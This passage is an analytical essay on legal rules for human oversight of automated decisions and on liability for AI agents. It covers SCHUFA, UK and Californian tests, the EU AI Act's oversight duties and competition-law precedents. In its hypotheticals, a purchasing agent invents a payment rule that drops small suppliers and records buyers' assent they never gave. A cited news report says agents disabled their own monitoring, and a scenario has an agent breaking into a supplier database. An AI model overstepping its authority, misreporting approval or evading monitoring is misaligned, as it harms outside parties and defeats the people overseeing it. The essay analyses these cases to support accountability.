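A lender may employ a person to decide on loans but leave that person little to do. The Court of Justice addressed this situation in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023) by examining the score the lender used. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

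The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and the applicant would have to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

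A company that sells scores for job applicants could be in SCHUFA's position if its customers reject nearly everyone below a certain score. It would then have duties of its own to the applicants, even though it never meets them and its customers' recruiters make the final choice.

The Court did not specify how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove reliance, because a bank's staff might study each file and refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants for the same reasons that lowered their scores. The bank could test how much the score affects decisions by having some staff decide a sample of these cases without seeing it. If they still refuse 93% of the applicants, the score changes little, but if they refuse only 60%, it probably accounts for many of the refusals.

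The European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the package's GDPR amendments in the summer of 2026, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The tests in the United Kingdom and California

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. Under this article, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so adding a token reviewer does not change how the decision is classified. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Parliament did not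 define "meaningful", but it gave a minister the power to specify cases that do or do not count.

The same Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. British organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. A retailer in Leeds whose recruiter approves automated rejections without reviewing them therefore owes applicants these safeguards, but it usually does not have to stop automating the decisions.

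The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of reviewers in its guidance on AI, much of which predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh up a recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with a system *and* cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. The retailer can therefore still defend constant agreement with evidence that its reviewers assessed the outputs. The regulator also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds reviewers misleading data to see whether they disagree with the system when they should. The planted purchase orders in the previous section apply the same idea.

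California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output without human involvement. For human involvement, the reviewer must:

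- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business has to notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

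An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The regulator dropped that part in 2025, so the rules now differ considerably from *SCHUFA*. If a loan officer in Sacramento understands a credit score, reads the rest of the file and then follows the score in nearly every case, the lender falls outside the Californian rules. In Germany, the same heavy reliance could bring the company that calculated the score within Article 22.

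### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by putting a real reviewer in charge, but this does not exempt it from the EU's AI Act, the general law on AI systems. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission confirmed in draft guidelines of May 2026 that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of this category. The retailer's recruitment system would therefore be high-risk however carefully the recruiter worked. The purchasing agent probably would not be, since choosing suppliers is not among the listed uses.

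The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mainly about how the provider designs the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in suitable measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

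- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of possible automation bias, or over-reliance on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Most of these requirements describe what an overseer is able to do. A recruitment system with a clear manual, a well-placed override button and a way to halt it might satisfy much of the list even if nobody ever overrode or halted it. This is reasonable as a rule for providers, who cannot watch every recruiter use the system, but it means that a system can be fit for oversight without anyone overseeing it.

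The reference to automation bias only requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, which a warning on the screen might do. Awareness is a modest safeguard, because a developer who knows that people approve prompts by reflex can still approve the next one by reflex. The system would protect applicants better if it made over-reliance harder, for instance by showing the recruiter the application before the recommendation.

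For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Separate verification probably catches more errors than having a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match. If each reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands, two working independently would catch about 25%.

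Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The retailer could not give the job to a trainee who does not understand the scores, or to a recruiter whose manager reverses every override. Neither article sets a minimum time per case, but a recruiter who has to clear 400 applications in a morning lacks the necessary support.

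The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the system's use. Someone who notices such a problem, says nothing and carries on leaves the retailer in breach of this duty, and their silence does not count as approving the system's behaviour on the applicants' behalf.

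### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The legislators cited unfinished technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for amending the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's full text.

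| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
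| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Omnibus kept the substance of Articles 14 and 26 but softened the separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. For the next year, the retailer must help the recruiter learn about the system. From December 2027, it must meet a stricter standard by putting someone with the necessary competence in charge of oversight.

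Many older systems may never come under the oversight duties. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act covers it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Under the Act, a retailer that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore keep using it with a token reviewer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption may not last long for AI agents, because providers update them often, but it is unclear how large an update must be to count as significant.

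Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply because the AI Act leaves data protection law intact. An applicant whom the retailer rejects this month can rely on it, and on the guidelines about token human oversight, without waiting for 2027.

Organisations that want to prepare have little official guidance on oversight itself. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised guidelines during 2026 on both the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of deployers. Neither set appears to have come out by early December. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. The newsletter datalawgy (2026) pointed out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they do not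 explain how to meet the requirements for systems that are.

Technical standards are also late. If a provider follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

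Two documents partly fill the gap. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has issued guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for certain deployers, which must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it and describe the oversight measures in that assessment. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. In a November 2026 opinion piece, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complained that nobody has explained how companies should organise oversight or who the overseer should be. That is a little unfair to AESIA, but it describes most deployers' position well.

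### Signs that a review was real

The European, British and Californian rules overlap a good deal. A reviewer needs information about the case, the competence to judge it, enough time, and authority to change the result. The organisation needs evidence that the reviewer used them. A deployer can measure at least one sign that each of these requirements is met, but any of these signs can mislead.

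| Element | Where it comes from | Measurable sign | How the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | GDPR guidelines, California, Article 14 | Share of cases in which the reviewer opened the file behind the score | Opening a file does not mean reading it |
| Competence | GDPR guidelines, California, Article 26 | Share of planted errors that the reviewer catches | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
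| Time | Implied by "necessary support" in Article 26 | Median seconds per case | A reviewer can wait before clicking |
| Authority to change the result | All of them | Share of attempted overrides that managers let stand | Reviewers who expect to lose may stop trying |
| Evidence of use | UK guidance, the Uber ruling | Override rate, with recorded reasons | It depends on how often the system is wrong |

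The time spent per case is most useful for ruling out a proper review. If a recruiter confirms 60 rejections in ten minutes, and an application takes at least a minute to read, the recruiter read no more than ten of them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account of its process, but nobody can study a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time per case is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the recruiter may have been doing something else.

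The override rate is the figure that people usually ask for first, and the hardest to interpret. Take the recruiter who confirmed all 2,000 rejections, and suppose that the system wrongly rejects 2% of the applicants it turns down. A fairly careful recruiter who notices half of those mistakes, and never overrides a correct recommendation, would override 1% of cases. The probability that such a recruiter gets through 2,000 cases without a single override is:

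0.99^2000 ≈ 0.000000002

That is about two in a billion, so the recruiter almost certainly was not reviewing the applications that carefully. But suppose the system is wrong about only one rejection in 1,000. The same recruiter would then override 0.05% of cases, and the probability of no overrides is:

0.9995^2000 ≈ 0.37

More than a third of careful recruiters would have the same spotless record. Without an estimate of how often the system is wrong, nobody can tell whether the 2,000 confirmations are strong evidence against the recruiter or almost no evidence at all.

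A low override rate above zero has the same problem. A recruiter who catches every mistake of a system that is wrong 2% of the time overrides 2% of its recommendations. So does a recruiter who catches one mistake in ten when the system is wrong 20% of the time. The second recruiter's employer wrongly rejects about 18 of every 100 people it turns down, even though the two override rates are the same.

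To estimate the error rate, the retailer could have another recruiter decide 200 random applications without seeing the system's recommendations. Some disagreements will be matters of taste, but a large number of them alongside a tiny override rate would suggest that recruiters are missing the system's mistakes. This check also guards against gaming the override rate. If managers decide that 3% is respectable, recruiters can reach it by reversing about one in thirty recommendations at random. Some unsuitable applicants will then get interviews, while the system's mistakes go through as before.

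Brief reasons also help if reviewers give them for some agreements as well as for overrides. If only overrides need a reason, agreeing is easier, as it was for RealPage's property managers. The retailer could ask recruiters for a one-sentence reason in a random tenth of all cases. Unlike a click, a note such as "Confirmed, no forklift licence" shows that the recruiter looked at the application.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

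In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and argued that they do harm. According to Green, people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies make it acceptable to use faulty or controversial algorithms, since a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and that they let an agency or vendor blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

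On this view, the retailer's recruiter is worse than useless, because the directors feel no need to ask whether the system is good enough to reject people by itself, as they might have done if there were no recruiter.

The claim that people struggle to oversee AI systems is well supported. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who work with high-risk AI and reported in 2025 that many providers rely on human oversight to reduce risks. It warned that oversight is not a blanket solution, because overseers may trust the system too much or miss its mistakes.

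Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a token reviewer no longer gives a company much legal protection. Uber cited its employees in Kraków as human reviewers and lost. A high-risk system stays high-risk whoever supervises it. Under Article 14, oversight addresses the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A strict reading of the article even supports Green, because a system that people cannot effectively oversee does not meet the requirement, and the provider may not sell it for a high-risk use.

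Human reviewers also hear individual complaints, which is a separate job from catching errors at scale. A rejected applicant who says that the system misread a career break as unemployment needs to talk to someone who can reopen the case. A reviewer who handles ten complaints a week, each with a reason attached, is in a much better position to judge each case than one who confirms 400 recommendations a day.

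The strength of this reply depends on how well the law is enforced. Uber's drivers had to go to court twice to show that the reviewers were a formality, and most rejected job applicants will never learn that there was anything to challenge. The strict reading of Article 14 would achieve little if a provider could satisfy it with a manual and a stop button. Green's proposal addresses this by moving the burden to an earlier stage. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an institution would have to justify and evaluate a system, and then submit it to democratic review and approval. In Green's version, the justification includes evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight.

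Democratic approval makes sense for a welfare office but hardly for a retailer's recruitment software. It would be easy, though, to require the retailer to show evidence that its human oversight works. Before using the software, the retailer could give its recruiters 200 old applications with 20 planted mistakes and see how many they catch. If they catch only three, the retailer should not count on them as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, restrict what the software may recommend, or not use the software. The Commission has yet to publish its guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, so it could still recommend a test like this.

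## Applying the case law to AI agents, and who answers for the result

Since the AI Act's oversight duties probably do not cover the retailer's purchasing agent, a supplier who loses business under the 30-day rule has to rely on more general law. *Eturas* is the closest precedent on what silence after a software notice proves, but it was about competing firms, and some of its reasoning does not apply to colleagues who share an AI agent.

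### How far the comparison with Eturas holds

The buyers all work through one system, as the travel agencies did. In both cases, a notice announced the rule and software then applied it by default. The discount cap protected the agencies' commission, and the 30-day rule lets the retailer keep its money for longer. If the retailer spends €1 million a month on goods and pays after 60 days instead of 30, it has roughly an extra €1 million in the bank at any time.

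That money belongs to the retailer, though, and a buyer on a fixed salary receives none of it. An agency's silence was suspicious partly because the agency had a reason to favor the cap. The retailer has a similar reason to favor the 30-day rule, but its buyers have little reason to.

A more serious difference is that cartel law punishes coordination between rivals, whereas colleagues are supposed to coordinate. If 12 buyers follow a lawful purchasing rule, their silence, unlike a silent competitor's, does not encourage or hide an unlawful plan. A buyer's knowledge of the rule is therefore much weaker evidence that the buyer agreed to it. This difference does not affect whether the notice shows that the buyer knew of the rule, which depends on ordinary evidence.

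The comparison is much closer if rival retailers use the same agent. Suppose the provider tells all its retail customers that the agent will stop buying from suppliers who want payment within 30 days. Each retailer can work out that its rivals will do the same, and the suppliers have few other places to sell. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks businesses may ultimately be responsible under competition law for what their AI agents do.

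The Competition Council also fined firms, not their employees. A travel agency sets its own discounts, while a buyer carries out an employer's policy and may reasonably take a notice in the employer's system as an instruction. This weakens the presumption against the buyers. The retailer is itself a firm, so the distinction does not help it, but a court would have to decide whose knowledge counts as the retailer's.

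Under EU competition law, a company is generally responsible for what its employees do in their work. The Court of Justice set narrower conditions for outside contractors in *VM Remonts* (2016), a Latvian case about a consultant who worked on rival companies' bids to supply food to schools. A company is responsible for what such a contractor does if it directed or controlled the contractor, knew of the collusion and meant to contribute, or could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. An AI agent that runs on the retailer's account and follows the retailer's instructions would seem to meet the condition of control, although it is neither an employee nor a contractor.

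Two other differences change what evidence a court should ask for, without undermining the presumption. The agencies received one important message, while an AI agent may post hundreds of notices a day. Sending a message was not enough to prove awareness even in *Eturas*, so a court would need better evidence that a buyer read the notice in question. The agencies also had a human administrator to write to. Nobody can fine an AI agent or expect it to appear in court, so the person at the retailer who receives objections to a rule should also answer for that rule.

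Finally, the agent may write the notice, set the default and interpret the replies. In Eturas, the administrator similarly claimed to have appraised the agencies' wishes, although the "Vote" e-mail may have reached only one of them. An AI agent can do this many times a day and act on its interpretation at once. If a buyer types "fine for now, but check with me about flowers", the agent might record an approval and drop the flower growers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission for more than people had meant. An agent's note that "the buyers agreed" should carry almost no weight unless the log also contains what the buyers wrote.

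### Twelve buyers and one notice

Suppose the retailer has 12 buyers and its log shows that five of them opened the notice. One of the five objected in writing, one regularly overrode the rule by ordering from excluded suppliers, and three did nothing. The Lithuanian court's method would sort them like this:

| Buyers | What the records show | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3, including the head buyer | Opened the notice and did nothing | Knew and did not oppose |
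| 1 | Opened it and objected in writing | Knew and opposed |
| 1 | Opened it and regularly overrode the rule | Knew and opposed |
| 7 | Nothing to show that they saw it | Not enough evidence of knowledge |

Only three of the 12 could count as having gone along with the rule, and the evidence against them is weaker than it looks. Some of the travel agencies had admitted that they knew about the cap, whereas the log shows only that a person or a program opened the notice. Even a buyer who read the whole notice would not have consented in Simmons's sense, because it included no request for objections.

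The buyer who overrode the rule has a good defence because, unlike the head buyer, they were responsible only for their own orders.

The seven remaining buyers show why a court has to look at each person separately. Suppose each had a 20% chance of hearing about the rule in some other way, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them knew is:

1 − 0.8^7 ≈ 79%

So at least one of the seven people in this group probably knew about the rule, even though any given member probably did not. Blaming all seven would mean blaming, on average, between five and six people who had never heard of it.

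This sorting is fair to the buyers but would do little for the suppliers. Suppose the rule cost suppliers €20,000 in orders from each buyer except the one who overrode it, or €220,000 in total. If someone had to answer only for the losses from buyers who knew about the rule and stayed silent, those would come to €60,000. Nobody would answer for the other €160,000, although the same software excluded the same suppliers on behalf of the same company.

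### The retailer's own choices

A court should therefore consider the retailer's position separately rather than treat it as the sum of what its buyers thought. The retailer chose the agent, connected it to the supplier list and decided which changes the agent could make without approval. The retailer could also audit the agent, for example by asking every Monday for a list of active rules and the orders they had blocked.

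The retailer may have endorsed the rule even if all 12 buyers missed the notice. If the finance director asked the agent to delay payments wherever possible and later praised the results, the retailer would struggle to disown a rule that did that. The evidence is weaker if the director only saw in a monthly report that the average time to pay had risen from 41 to 55 days, because the director then knew about an effect of the rule but not the rule itself. A two-week increase is still a good reason to investigate, and a director who ignored it may have accepted the risk that the explanation would be unwelcome.

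If nobody at the retailer ever looked, it is more accurate to say that the retailer was careless than that it agreed. Whether carelessness is enough depends on the supplier's claim, because a company can be negligent without knowing what its software is doing but cannot unknowingly join a concerted practice.

### Changing one fact at a time

**No override exists.** The buyer who used to order from excluded suppliers can no longer do so. If that buyer doesn't write to anyone, the log now shows four people, rather than three, who knew and did nothing. It would be unfair to count the fourth as agreeing, because that buyer holds the same opinion and has only lost the means of showing it. The other buyers' compliance is also no longer evidence of agreement, since they have no choice. The retailer is in a worse position because it gave an agent control over its suppliers and left its staff no way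 to correct the agent.

**The notice is one of 300 that day.** Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. The log should then show how each buyer opened the notice. A buyer who opened only four notices that day, including this one, probably chose to read it. If another marked all 300 as read within two minutes, the entry "opened" is almost no proof that the buyer read the notice, and that buyer belongs with the seven. The retailer cannot use the volume as an excuse in the same way, because it could have told the agent to send fewer notices or to put changes affecting suppliers at the top.

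A rule that drops small flower growers because they insist on payment within 30 days could well be unlawful in the EU. Directive 2019/633, on unfair trading practices in the food supply chain, generally requires larger buyers to pay smaller suppliers of perishable farm products, which can include cut flowers, within 30 days. It also prohibits retaliation against suppliers who exercise their rights.

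If the exclusion is unlawful, the buyers' agreement does not change that, and the retailer cannot defend itself by pointing out that nobody objected. The buyers who knew have a stronger duty to object because the exclusion unlawfully harms outsiders. But a court also has to be more careful in deciding what they knew, especially if it might punish them personally. Someone who read "suppliers with payment code B excluded" may not have known that code B meant growers asking for what the law already gives them.

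**The buyers were told to trust the agent.** If managers have said that the agent's rules reflect company policy and that second-guessing them wastes time, a buyer who stays silent is following instructions. The silence is almost no evidence of the buyer's view. It is better evidence of the retailer's, because by giving that instruction the retailer approved in advance whatever a reasonable person would expect the agent to do. But a manager who tells buyers to trust the agent with routine purchasing has not agreed to let it pay bribes, and the instruction does not excuse a buyer who notices a bribe and says nothing.

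### Authority, liability and blame

When people ask whether the buyers endorsed the rule, they may want to know any of three things:

- whether the agent had authority to act for the retailer;
- whether the retailer is liable to people outside it;
- whether an individual overseer is to blame.

Authority depends mainly on what the retailer allowed the agent to do, or led others to believe it could do. If the retailer tells suppliers that it will honour the agent's orders up to €100,000, an order for €90,000 normally binds the retailer even if none of its staff saw the order. Silence can matter when the agent exceeds the limit. If this happens ten times and the retailer pays each time without comment, a supplier may reasonably conclude that the limit no longer applies.

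A company can be liable for something it never authorised. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt. The tribunal did not require proof that an employee had read the chatbot's answer or agreed with it.

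Conversely, an individual can be at fault even when the agent had authority and the retailer owes the supplier nothing. A retailer is usually free to choose its suppliers, so if the 30-day rule is lawful, an excluded supplier may have no claim even if all 12 buyers and the board voted for the rule. The retailer could still fairly criticize the head buyer for letting the agent drop a grower that customers liked.

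Evidence about awareness and silence is most useful for judging individuals. For the other two, it is often simpler to look at what the retailer set up.

### Should deployers answer whether or not anyone agreed?

The law on AI agents is still unsettled. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of who is responsible when an agent harms consumers "wide open." But several official statements and at least one court ruling in 2026 put responsibility on the company using the AI system, without making this depend on whether its staff had approved what the system did.

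The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, said in March that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent (*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026). The CMA expects businesses to test their agents, monitor them and correct problems quickly. If an agent that handles refunds repeatedly overlooks the shop's extended returns period, the shop should change the agent's instructions. Breaking consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). It also concerns customers, so the excluded suppliers could cite it only as an analogy.

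On 9 June, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, describing them as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

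Google's defence resembles the claim that a buyer who received a notice has accepted what follows. In both cases a company gives people a warning and a chance to check, then tries to hold them responsible for not checking. The Munich court refused to let a general warning shift responsibility in this way. But Google had built the system and offered it to the public itself, so the ruling does not settle how a retailer and its provider should divide responsibility.

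According to Heaton's summary, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue more broadly that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and it should not escape liability by using software instead.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, defended a similar view in September. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson compared an agent to a tool, arguing that nobody asks what to do about a tool that does what it was told. The comparison fits an agent that follows an instruction better than one that came up with the 30-day rule by itself when the retailer had only asked for better cash flow.

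The better reasons for holding the retailer responsible in that case are that it decided to use an agent that invents rules, it profits from those rules, and it can restrict or insure against them. A flower grower can do none of this and cannot see the notices. Holding the retailer responsible regardless of agreement would also leave it little to gain from posting notices that nobody reads, because an unread notice would no longer change who pays.

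The approach has limits. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate subcommittee that hacking laws fit AI agents badly because they require intent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, covers people who access a computer intentionally. If the retailer's agent breaks into a supplier's price database without anyone asking it to, the supplier may be able to claim damages from the retailer, but a prosecutor has to find someone with the required intent. What people knew then matters again, particularly if the head buyer learned of the first break-in and let the agent continue.

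It may also be harsh on small deployers. A shop with four employees cannot test an agent that its provider updates every week. It may be able to recover its losses from the provider, but only if the contract allows this, and a shop that size usually has to accept the provider's terms. This is a reason to make providers share the cost, but not a good reason to leave the grower with the loss.

### When the provider shares responsibility

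Competition law can already penalise companies that help others break it. AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, worked for producers of heat stabilisers who fixed prices and divided up customers. It organised meetings, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two infringements.

In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a consultancy could be liable for its part in a heat stabiliser cartel even though it neither made nor sold heat stabilisers. AC-Treuhand had argued that it could not have joined the cartel because it had no competition of its own to restrict. Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl issues Opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports that the Advocate General agreed that such a consultancy could not be liable. The Court found nothing in the Treaty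 that limits the prohibition to firms active on the affected market. It reasoned that, on AC-Treuhand's reading, the authorities could not stop a company from actively contributing to a cartel as long as it did business in a different market.

AC-Treuhand was liable because it had contributed actively and "in full knowledge of the facts". Under the general test for cartel participants, which the Court repeated, the Commission must show that a company meant to contribute to the common aims, and that it either knew what the others were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand easily met this test because the purpose of its services was to make the cartel work.

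Lawrance and Linsner considered *Eturas* consistent with this ruling and warned platform operators about putting anticompetitive restrictions in their terms. They were writing about rules that people had chosen, but with an AI agent, much depends on how the rule came about.

A provider closely resembles AC-Treuhand if it deliberately designs its agent to align rival retailers' payment terms, but not if it sells a general purchasing agent and doesn't know that one customer's copy excludes flower growers. The case is harder if the agents of six rival retailers start excluding the same suppliers, and the provider's engineers notice the pattern in their logs in March, but the provider leaves the agents running until September. From March, the provider can hardly claim that the coordination was unforeseeable. But each retailer may have thought its agent was acting alone, and a court would then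 struggle to find any cartel for the provider to facilitate.

*AC-Treuhand* leaves a gap when software coordinates competitors before any person knows about it. Requiring the provider to monitor for such coordination would help close that gap without treating the retailers as if they had agreed.

### Blame for the nearest person

Legal liability and public blame often fall on different people. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator for a failure that the operator had limited power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

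One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and for weeks managers had tolerated a pipe that kept clogging. Although the operators made a bad mistake, other people had made that mistake much more likely.

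In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver had been looking down. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber. In 2023, the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

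Elish does not think this happens with every automated system. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time they became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and well publicised, and when they had some information but not enough to act well.

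She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. A handful of famous accidents also cannot show how common the pattern is. But she argues that perceptions influence official reports, and that people may not use their legal rights if they believe they were at fault.

The head buyer could easily end up in a moral crumple zone. Suppose a newspaper reports that the retailer's AI agent has dropped 40 small growers, and the retailer replies that its head buyer "was notified and raised no objection". That may be true, but it leaves out who bought the agent, who let it change the supplier list without approval and who decided that buyers should receive 300 notices a day. The retailer is using the record of the notice to protect itself, though that record might have helped to protect the growers.

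Making the retailer pay does not fully solve this, because the retailer can compensate the growers and then dismiss the head buyer. It would be fairer to compare the head buyer with how other people would have done in the same job. If buyers with the same workload miss nine out of ten planted test rules, someone who missed the 30-day rule did no worse than most, and the retailer should change the job before it disciplines anyone. A head buyer who discussed the rule with a colleague, understood what it would do to the growers and left it in place does not have that excuse.
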